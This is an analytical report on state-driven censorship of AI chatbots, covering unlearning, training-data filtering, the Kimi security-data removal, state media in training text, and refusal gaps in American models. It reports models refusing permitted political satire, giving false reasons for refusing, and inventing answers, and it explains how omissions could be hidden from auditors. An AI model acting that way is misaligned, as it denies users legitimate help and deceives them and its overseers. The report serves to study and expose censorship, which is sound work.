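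Further training brings back more of the removed material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several common methods quickly recovered the forgotten material when trained on it again. The paper's own method held up better, but not as well as retraining without the material. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that almost perfectly suppressed the target facts in its main test, but it also became less effective when the model was retrained on those facts.

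These tests give the model the forgotten text again, so some of the recovery could be ordinary learning. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty training on unrelated examples led models to state censored facts. That result is less open to this objection, but their models had not gone through unlearning.

Resistance to retraining can also be a sign that unlearning has broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), 16 unlearned versions of four models regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subject after retraining. Unlearning had changed 14 of them without wrecking them. Three versions of Llama 3.1 that unlearning had wrecked regained at most 1.2 points. A censor could therefore make the removal last, but only by leaving the chatbot too damaged for anyone to want to use.

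*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tests a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model. The measure predicted fairly well how much knowledge would return after retraining, but not which facts. A company could therefore tell its regulator that most of the forbidden material was gone, but it couldn't promise that any particular event, such as the June 1989 crackdown, had been removed.

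### How much more durable data filtering is

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (short fragments of text) of retraining on the missing biology. The post-training safeguards they compared failed more than ten times sooner. One quickly lost its effect even when the researchers retrained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. A company that adapts an open model for its own business could therefore accidentally undo post-training suppression, but it would not restore facts that a filter had kept out.

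The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities in standard tests. But the models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. The researchers also acknowledge that stronger retraining methods might recover more of the filtered knowledge.

Rathi and Radford wanted models that lacked medical knowledge but still understood biology, and they had less success when they removed whole documents from the training data. A model trained on the filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model as one whose medical knowledge had been removed by unlearning. This is probably because medical sentences are scattered through articles about other subjects. When Rathi and Radford instead replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker, the filtered model needed 13 times as much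 retraining as the unlearned one.

Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Developers can make removal harder to reverse by combining data filtering with unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also ran unlearning steps during pre-training rather than afterward. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

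If these results carry over to history, they matter more to a censor than any improvement in unlearning a finished model, because the omission would last after the weights are public. But they may not carry over, because a model needs far less text to learn about a single event, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, than to relearn a large field like medicine or biology.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

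Moonshot supplied a rare commercial example in October 2026. It removed security-related material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still very capable at hacking.

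According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security content in its mid-training data, which a model learns from between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives a score. The company removed both but kept general programming. It did not retrain the underlying model from scratch, so that model kept whatever it had learned about security in pre-training.

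The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed:

- Improvement without the security material: 81 − 33.3 = 47.7 points
- Further improvement with it: 90.5 − 81 = 9.5 points

People who are very good at reading and writing code can find flaws in it, and the same seems to be true of models. Moonshot could have reduced the score further by removing more programming material, but that would have made the model worse at the work customers pay for.

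The case shows that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, can remove a subject from part of a model's training and measure the result. It isn't evidence that Moonshot has done the same with political history, and the small effect on hacking is weak evidence of how well that would work.

### Why a historical event behaves differently

A model can't reconstruct the events of a massacre from general knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether a model can rediscover an algorithm after unlearning it, with or without hints. The question makes sense for algorithms because they follow from principles the model still knows. A model that knew about the protests and martial law in May 1989 might guess that something bad happened next, but it couldn't deduce which roads the troops took or that a man stopped a column of tanks.

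An event should be easier to remove than a skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. A censor could therefore have more success removing the facts of a crackdown than sympathy for protesters.

A famous event is hard to filter out completely because so many kinds of text mention it. The Tiananmen massacre of June 1989 comes up in biographies, song lyrics, film reviews and the histories of companies that left China that summer. Some texts use coded terms such as "May 35th", which a basic keyword list would miss. If 100,000 training documents mention the massacre and a filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain. Nobody knows exactly how many a large model needs to learn about the event, but models can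 learn a lot from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They also warn that more capable models may learn from the few examples a filter misses.

The best demonstration of this problem comes from models that researchers tried to train without modern history. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM only on text that was supposed to date from 1913 or earlier. One version still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the researchers also traced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the training data. Library records dated some journals by the year the series began, so later volumes ended up in the training data.

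Such leaks were rare, with at most 0.6% of the TypewriterLM versions' answers about later events showing real knowledge of them. But at most 20.5% of their answers about events they were supposed to have learned about passed the same test, so the models weren't very good at learning facts in general. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, talkie, trained on text written before 1931. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie had still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933.

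Removing everything after a certain date is much easier than removing one event from modern text, because a developer can reject most books by their publication date without reading them. A censor who wanted to remove the Tiananmen Square crackdown but keep the rest of 1989 would have to check every document about that year and most documents about China since then.

Removed facts can also return in post-training. Luo and colleagues worried that answers written by a modern model would introduce modern knowledge and language, so they allowed only answers built from the words of old documents. A company that trained its chatbot on answers from an American model would need similar precautions to keep out knowledge of the June 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

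Web search is an even simpler way around filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it well. A chatbot whose training data never mentioned the massacre could likewise find an article about it and summarise it accurately. The company would have to filter the search results too, as Chinese services already do.

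### Damage to related knowledge

A filter strict enough to catch most traces of the June 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would also remove much unrelated history. Filtering on the word "Tiananmen" would remove accounts of Mao proclaiming the People's Republic from the gate in 1949 and of students protesting there in 1919. Filtering on the date would have the same problem, because Poland held its first partly free election since the Second World War on 4 June 1989. A filter that removes whole documents would delete an article on the fall of communism in Europe because of one paragraph about Beijing.

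Removing individual tokens reduces the damage to a model's other knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical tokens slightly weakened the models' knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject, and had no noticeable effect on more distant ones. Safety researchers can therefore remove dangerous knowledge while keeping a model useful. A censor can use the same method to remove knowledge of a massacre from a model that can still pass an exam on Chinese history.

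Some damage is unavoidable, however, because one event explains others. Zhao Ziyang, the head of the Communist Party, lost his post in June 1989 after opposing the use of force, and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. The European Union has banned arms sales to China since that month. A model with no knowledge of the crackdown can state both facts but can't explain either. If a user asks for the reason, it may make one up. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes did this with medical questions, giving fluent answers that were completely wrong.

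Attempts to replace a fact with a falsehood have had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added these versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the real subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the field without teaching them a consistent set of falsehoods. They also note that an earlier, smaller experiment by Anthropic succeeded. A government with one consistent official account would probably find replacing facts easier, since state media repeat that account in thousands of articles.

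### One model that refuses and one that never learned

Suppose a company trains two nearly identical models and publishes the weights of both. One learned about the events of June 1989 from its training data and was then trained to refuse to discuss them. The other's training data contained no trace of them.

Suppose a student asks two models what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, one that refuses to answer and one from which the facts have been removed. The refusal alerts the student that there is something to look for, and the student may still get the facts by rephrasing the question or asking again. The second model might describe the protests in April and May and then stop, or write that it knows of no major event there that June. Rephrasing won't help, because the model no longer contains the facts, and the student has little reason to be suspicious.

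The comparison changes if the student supplies a newspaper article from the time. A model that never learned of the massacre will summarise the article like any other, since nobody trained it to avoid the subject. A model trained to refuse may decline, although DeepSeek's R1 did summarise censored articles. If both models had uncensored web search, the first could therefore answer more honestly than the second.

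A censor could try to close that gap by both filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that this combination works surprisingly well. After being trained to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered models refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing many other questions. A model can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject without having been trained on much of it. But their filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A model trained without any material on modern Chinese politics might likewise struggle to distinguish the political questions its makers wanted it to answer from the ones they wanted it to refuse.

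An auditor can learn much more from a model that refuses to state the facts than from one that lacks them, because techniques such as honesty training can draw out facts the model still contains. The company then has to explain why the model withholds them. If the model lacks the facts, a checklist would show only that they are missing, and the company could blame sparse training data.

The auditor would then have to look for a suspiciously well-defined gap in what the model can describe. It would be odd if a model could describe Hu Yaobang's death in April 1989 and the Soviet leader's visit to Beijing in May but nothing from June. With the weights, an auditor could also measure the probability the model assigns to an accurate description of each event. Luo and colleagues used such a measure to compare events across three centuries. Their historical models assigned lower probability to descriptions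 of events after their cutoff dates, whereas a modern model showed no such drop. A sharp drop for June 1989 alone, repeated over many different descriptions, would suggest that someone had removed the event, but it would not show who asked for the removal.

Later developers could easily repair the refusing model, since a little further training can undo much of the suppression, but they would have to teach the ignorant model the facts. For biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to this would be getting good training text, because experts have to write or select it. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for one set of documents and test questions. Good text about June 1989 is free online, including encyclopedia articles, declassified cables and witness accounts, and another model could rewrite it in many forms for training.

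But a developer can restore only what it knows is missing. Any competent developer outside China would think of Tiananmen, but few would think of a small-town protest over land seizures that three local websites reported before censors deleted the pages. Data filtering would be most effective for such an event, because the training data would contain few traces of it, removing them would damage little related knowledge, and probably nobody would check whether the event was missing.

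The company could restore the facts at any time, because it would know which documents it had removed. Rathi and Radford, writing about dangerous science, suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, since restoring the missing material is fairly cheap for the developer. The Chinese government could use the same arrangement for history, as its officials have long received news reports that the public may not read.

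### Ball and Hackemann's argument

Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who make models safer are also equipping censors. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend, serve whatever aim the developers give them.
2. States can compel developers to adopt the state's aims.
3. Better alignment methods therefore make better censorship.

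Their comparison of the methods shows what each demands of a censor:

| | Filtering of pre-training data | Post-training | Control of the running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
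| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Data filtering is very expensive only for a company that has to retrain an existing model from scratch. A company that is about to train a new model anyway only has to add the filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues report that running their classifier took 0.83% of the computing power used for training. Since leading developers often release new models, cost is a weaker barrier than the table suggests.

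The evidence strongly supports the premise that the methods can serve any aim, though not all aims equally well. O'Brien and colleagues write that their procedure can work for other subjects. Only its documents and labels are specific to biology. Filtering seems to suit facts better than attitudes, however, and removing security material had only a modest effect on Kimi's hacking. Ball and Hackemann answer the objection that "censorship" is a meaningless term because all training suppresses something. They argue that misuse is clear when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else.

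The premise that governments can compel developers is true of China and, to a large extent, Russia. Governments rarely build the models themselves, as Ball and Hackemann point out, but they can make approval or market access depend on obedience. This power is weaker where companies can sue the government, and it doesn't extend to foreign developers that do no business in the country.

Better removal methods give censors more power only if they remove something that currently limits censors. On their own services, Chinese companies can already block a question about June 1989 almost every time with a simple filter, and better unlearning would barely improve on that. But censors lack a way to make omissions last in models with open weights and to hide those omissions from auditors. Research on data filtering and resistance to retraining could help with both.

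More accurate classifiers would also help censors. Rathi and Radford trained a small single-subject classifier that outperformed a larger general-purpose model. A censor with such a classifier could block fewer innocent questions, which would reduce both the commercial cost of censorship and the number of users who notice it and are annoyed.

China's official tests mostly examine a model's answers, and the training-data checks allow some forbidden text. A company that can pass with ordinary filtering and post-training has little reason to pay to erase the facts more thoroughly. Nobody appears to have documented a developer using unlearning or weight editing to remove a political event. Companies could have more reason to use these methods if regulators started to worry about what people do with downloaded models.

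Advances in alignment research help auditors as well as censors. Auditors use alignment techniques to draw out censored facts and to find political patterns in models' internal activity, though they gain least when a developer has filtered the training data.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They argue that unsafe chatbots have already contributed to suicides and that criminals would exploit models without safeguards. They also call for more transparency and competition, and for researchers to think honestly about misuse.

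### Objections and replies

Removal tools can give censors a power that bans don't, because they let a government offer the public a useful model that leaves out the facts it dislikes. Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the objection that governments can simply ban models they dislike, and note that Western models are not available in China. But a country that banned every capable model would fall behind economically. China bans foreign chatbots and controls domestic ones, which suggests that its officials see the two measures as complementary. Users may also never notice that an event is missing from a model, whereas a ban is obvious to everyone it affects.

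A more serious objection is that today's methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. Research on unlearning supports this, and testers keep recovering suppressed facts from Chinese models. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) help protect freedom, because people in repressive countries could use them much as they use VPNs to get around internet blocks.

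Hiding a fact is often enough for a censor, though, because most people ask a question once, in ordinary words, and don't know how to retrain a model. Jailbreaks also work only if the model still contains the fact, so they would fail against thorough data filtering. The objection is a good reason to doubt that censors have gained much so far, but they could still do so later.

Courts are the remaining safeguard. Ball and Hackemann think the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, and they point to European laws against manipulating the public. They add that such laws work only if governments are willing and technically able to check compliance. American free speech rules might also protect a company that chooses to slant its model, so an official might be able to informally persuade a company to make changes that a court would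 probably not let the official order.

This objection limits where the argument applies. The argument doesn't help people in China or Russia, where courts enforce the state's speech rules, and the Turkish order against Grok shows that a court can itself be the censor. Even independent judges can't act until someone brings a case. When a government blocks a website, the owner knows and can sue. But if a company quietly left an event out of its training data after a phone call from a ministry, people might not notice in time to sue.

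## How one state's omissions reach users in other countries

A state's omissions can reach users in other countries in three ways. Foreign companies build products on models whose developers had to satisfy the state's rules for chatbots. Foreign developers also train their own models on text that the state wrote or censored. Some American models refuse to help people criticise governments that punish criticism at home. Only the first of these begins with a state's demand on a developer, so the other two could spread omissions without anyone having ordered it.

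### Chinese models in foreign products

Several of the strongest families of open-weight models come from China, as Ko notes in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), and companies elsewhere can build on them without paying for the weights. Alibaba's Qwen has more than three billion downloads, which shows that it is now a common component of other people's software. The figure is a poor guide to how many people read Qwen's answers, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

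A company that builds on such a model inherits whatever omissions are in its weights. These matter a great deal in a homework helper or a news summariser, though hardly at all in a product that only handles refunds. The problem also extends to questions about countries other than China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes a test that put the same 40 questions about each of 36 other countries to four Chinese models, on subjects from food to press freedom. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

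In English, material about China displaced the country in question in 551 of 5,760 answers, or just under 10%. The rate was much higher on the ten most affected topics, and for three of the models it rose sharply in Mandarin:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

A company that tested GLM-5 only in English would probably have approved it. CEIAS counted questions about Taiwan separately, and 81% of the answers to them went wrong. Qwen's answer about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

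The test is limited because each question was asked only once and another AI model, Claude, scored the answers. The models were also accessed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore show what a foreign developer who buys access this way is likely to get, but they can't show what is in the weights.

When an exported model leaves out the shootings of June 1989, the omission still meets the definition of a mandated one. The foreign company that passes on the answer is under no order, but the fact is missing because of a rule that bound the original developer. An answer that replaces Estonia's human rights record with Chinese slogans is instead a by-product of the mandate, since Beijing has no obvious reason to hide that record. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall is another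 by-product.

### Attempts to retrain the omissions away

A foreign company can retrain a Chinese model before using it. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity released in 2025. The original R1 left some questions unanswered, which is a problem for a search company like Perplexity. In an example from Ollama's *r1-1776*, a listing on a site that distributes models, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price produced a statement of Beijing's position on Taiwan instead of an answer.

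Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and AI judges, and says the model kept its reasoning ability. In the tests described earlier, Rager and colleagues found no refusals in the full model, but compression had brought some back in the copy customers were using.

People who run large models on their own hardware usually need compressed copies. Ollama shows about 405,000 apparent downloads of R1 1776, and some of those users may have a compressed copy that behaves differently from the model Perplexity tested.

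Retraining also lets somebody else choose the answers. Perplexity did not disclose exactly where its replacement answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. No state is known to have dictated them, but users can't check what Perplexity considered accurate.

Volunteers also publish models edited to stop refusing questions. These models can still reflect state censorship, though people often assume they don't. Ko compared a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an edited copy. The edit removed every refusal on questions about 1989 but left much of the reframing. The edited model still used Beijing's official names for the events without attributing them to Beijing, and it still affirmed in English and in both Chinese scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

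Giving the edited model four sentences of instructions worked much better than the edit alone. The model then scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position on Taiwan) to +1 (the Taiwanese government's position). A company can easily add such instructions, but only for omissions it already knows about.

### State media in the training text of American models

A developer in California can pick up part of the Chinese government's account without using a Chinese model. *State media control influences large language models*, by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, examines how this might happen, starting with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They counted two documents as a match if they shared so many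 five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. That is 41 times the number of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages in the collection, but the comparison is slightly unfair because it counts copied text from anywhere on the web against pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

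Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked all those sites would still have kept about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents, because other websites had copied the text.

American companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce text from the official articles. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those articles. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the text was in the models' training data, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

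Researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had very little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on government-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where about 50% would be expected if the training had no effect. Further training on other state-controlled news or on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

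For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that it was, as did a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The experiment shows that training on scripted articles can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how strongly such articles affect ChatGPT. It may exaggerate the effect in commercial models because the articles were added late in training, when text tends to influence a model more.

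The evidence from commercial models comes from asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into the same language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the originally Chinese answer to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When AI judges compared answers from four models, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

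### The same pattern in 37 countries

If state control of the media shapes models through their training text, the effect should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues picked 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked four American models about each country's politics in that language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than the English answers. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

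This is a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in many ways. Some languages might lead models to write more politely about any government. The researchers tested for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English.

All the commercial models in the original study are now obsolete, but the researchers have repeated the work with newer ones, including GPT-5.5. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings hold. They also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence the models in the past.

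These results mostly concern favourable opinions rather than missing facts. In one example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The Chinese answer is more favourable to Beijing, but it doesn't omit any particular event.

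### Simplified and traditional characters

*The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) raised the possibility that censored training text affects a model's answers. Answers in Chinese could also favour Beijing simply because many Chinese speakers do. To test for an effect of censorship, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared answers to questions written in mainland China's simplified characters and in traditional characters. The questions had the same words and grammar in both scripts, so translation couldn't explain any difference.

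When asked about the Uyghurs in traditional Chinese characters, ChatGPT described large-scale camps and forced assimilation. When asked in simplified characters, it left out the camps and wrote about music, festivals and "some tense relations between Uyghurs and Han people". The camps are well documented, so this was a real omission, but no Chinese rule required OpenAI to make it.

The overall results for the seven American models are more mixed. A program trained to recognise text from censored sources flagged significantly more of the simplified answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, but more of the traditional answers from two Claude models. Contrary to expectations, the models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified, though one Gemini model accounts for most of that gap. Ahmed and colleagues call their evidence "conclusive", which is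 too strong. They also acknowledge that cultural differences, or the amount of text available in each script, could explain some of their findings.

Ko found a much larger difference in a newer American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. It rated the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" as true with a probability of 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Nvidia had tested the model for bias only in English.

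The cause could be ordinary web text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Beijing's terms appeared 3.7 times as often in text about Taiwan written in simplified characters as in text written in traditional characters. But Nvidia also lists training data generated with Chinese developers' models, and Ko can't tell whether that data contributed. If it did, an omission could pass from a Chinese model into an American one. This transfer is far from automatic, since models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 picked up very little of its suppression.

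Training text appears to influence models less than direct control does, as Pan and Xu's language comparison suggested. In a separate test by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

### American models that won't criticise certain leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or Xi Jinping. The Associated Press reported the finding in July 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta pays into but doesn't control. Nic Suzor, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver led the research, and Meta had no part in it.

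The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address. They chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). For four leaders or institutions in each, they made seven requests, five times over:

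10 models × 10 places × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repetitions = 14,000

Technical failures reduced this to 13,524 answers. The difference appeared in two of the seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. These are the rates for eight of the models:

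| Model | Restrictive countries | Permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models varied widely around this average. Three treated both groups of countries almost equally, and Google made one model with a large gap and another with none. Developers can evidently avoid such a gap.

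The models' explanations for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused most requests for a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan. One refusal stated that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but the model wrote all five flyers requested against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause, but suggests that training text, later training and companies' worries about legal risk may all contribute. Concern for users' safety is another possible cause. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so it could reasonably be read as asking for a flyer to hand out there, which is far more dangerous in Riyadh than in London. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest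 against China or Saudi Arabia, but it didn't test a request that placed the protest in Brisbane. Safety is a weak reason to refuse a limerick, though the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

Local law can't fully explain these refusals either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with Taiwan as sensitive.

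The companies have done little to help settle the question. The Associated Press emailed several of them for comment. Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026).

These refusals do not meet the definition of a mandated omission, because a flyer or a limerick is criticism rather than a documented fact, and there is no evidence that any government made a demand on the American developers. The study shows that some models are less willing to help with political speech about repressive governments, but it does not show that they hide what those governments have done. Researchers could test for that by asking the same models for facts, such as how many people Thailand has prosecuted for insulting the king.

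### Whether users can choose another model

People outside China can use other chatbots, which helps more with open refusals than with reframing. Someone in Toronto who gets a refusal from DeepSeek can ask another chatbot within a minute, and someone who wants a poem mocking Xi can try Grok. Users rarely notice reframing, so they are less likely to look elsewhere when it happens.

A reader of simplified Chinese who switches from Qwen to an American model may escape most of the deliberate suppression but still get answers affected by censored training text. Ahmed and colleagues found that asking the question in English and requesting an answer in Chinese reduced the bias in most models without removing it, but people who don't know English can't use this method.

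Speakers of smaller languages probably have the fewest alternatives. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web text available for training models in Uyghur. That state media is not necessarily all Chinese, but a Uyghur exile who asks in Uyghur about the camps may be relying on a model trained on few independent accounts in that language, and switching to another company's model won't increase the number available.

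Price matters more to companies than to individuals. A start-up that wants to run a model on its own computers can get a capable Chinese one for free, but retraining it as Perplexity did takes money and expertise. If the start-up's customers rarely ask about politics, it has little commercial reason to pay for retraining or a more expensive model.

People who use a travel site's assistant or a school's tutoring software usually have no say in which model the company picks, and may never learn its name. Because of China's labelling rule, a user in Shanghai may know more about where an answer came from than a user in Chicago.

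## What international rules could do

Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Governments that control what chatbots tell people usually claim authority over information within their own borders, but under the treaty a state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests. A rule that keeps the Tiananmen massacre out of a chatbot's answers fails all three. However, China has never ratified the treaty, and recent international agreements on AI barely address suppressed facts.

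### Article 19 and the Tiananmen question

The main guide to Article 19 is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors the treaty. The comment predates ChatGPT, but it covers websites, search engines and any other "electronic or other such information dissemination system", a description that fits chatbots reasonably well.

The right belongs to the person asking, and the main duty falls on the state. Suppose a country has joined the treaty and adopted rules like China's, and a student there asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. If the chatbot refuses to answer because of those rules, the government has to justify them. A company that leaves out the massacre purely by its own choice does not breach the treaty.

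Legality requires a public rule that is precise enough for people to know what they may do and that doesn't give officials "unfettered discretion". China's rules are public, but a developer can't tell from a ban on harming "the nation's image" which true statements are forbidden. The Hangzhou company that failed its official test had to ask other firms what had gone wrong. The wording of Russia's ban on "discrediting" the army is just as vague, although court judgments have at least made it clear that talking about Bucha is dangerous.

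The treaty's closed list of legitimate aims includes the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health and morals, but not a country's image. The Committee reads "others" as people, individually or as members of a community, so a government can't use this ground to protect its own reputation. The Committee also says that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army.

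The remaining possible justifications are security and public order. The Committee rejects the use of security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security, though a Chinese official could argue that remembering 1989 might set off new unrest. That fear isn't absurd, since the protests of that year began as mourning for Hu Yaobang.

Necessity and proportionality are the hardest tests for a censor to pass. The government must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat" and choose the least intrusive measure that works. A model that answers one student's question about events 37 years ago isn't urging anyone to protest. If officials feared a particular gathering, they could try to justify limits on calls to attend it, but permanently blocking the history is a far broader measure.

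The necessity requirement matters more here than the legality requirement, because a government could fix a vague law by publishing an exact list of banned events, and a student still wouldn't learn about a massacre on the list.

The Committee also opposes laws that punish opinions about historical facts, including general bans on mistaken opinions. This position counts against broad European denial laws as well as Chinese ones. In 1996, however, it accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson because his statements could stir up antisemitism. The Committee can therefore accept a denial law if it is narrow and prevents a specific harm.

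### Which states the treaty binds

The treaty had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. They include Russia, India, Turkey, Vietnam, Thailand, Iran, Belarus, the United States and every member of the European Union. China signed on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified, so it is not fully bound, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted. A country that has only signed must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, which gives lawyers little basis for legal arguments.

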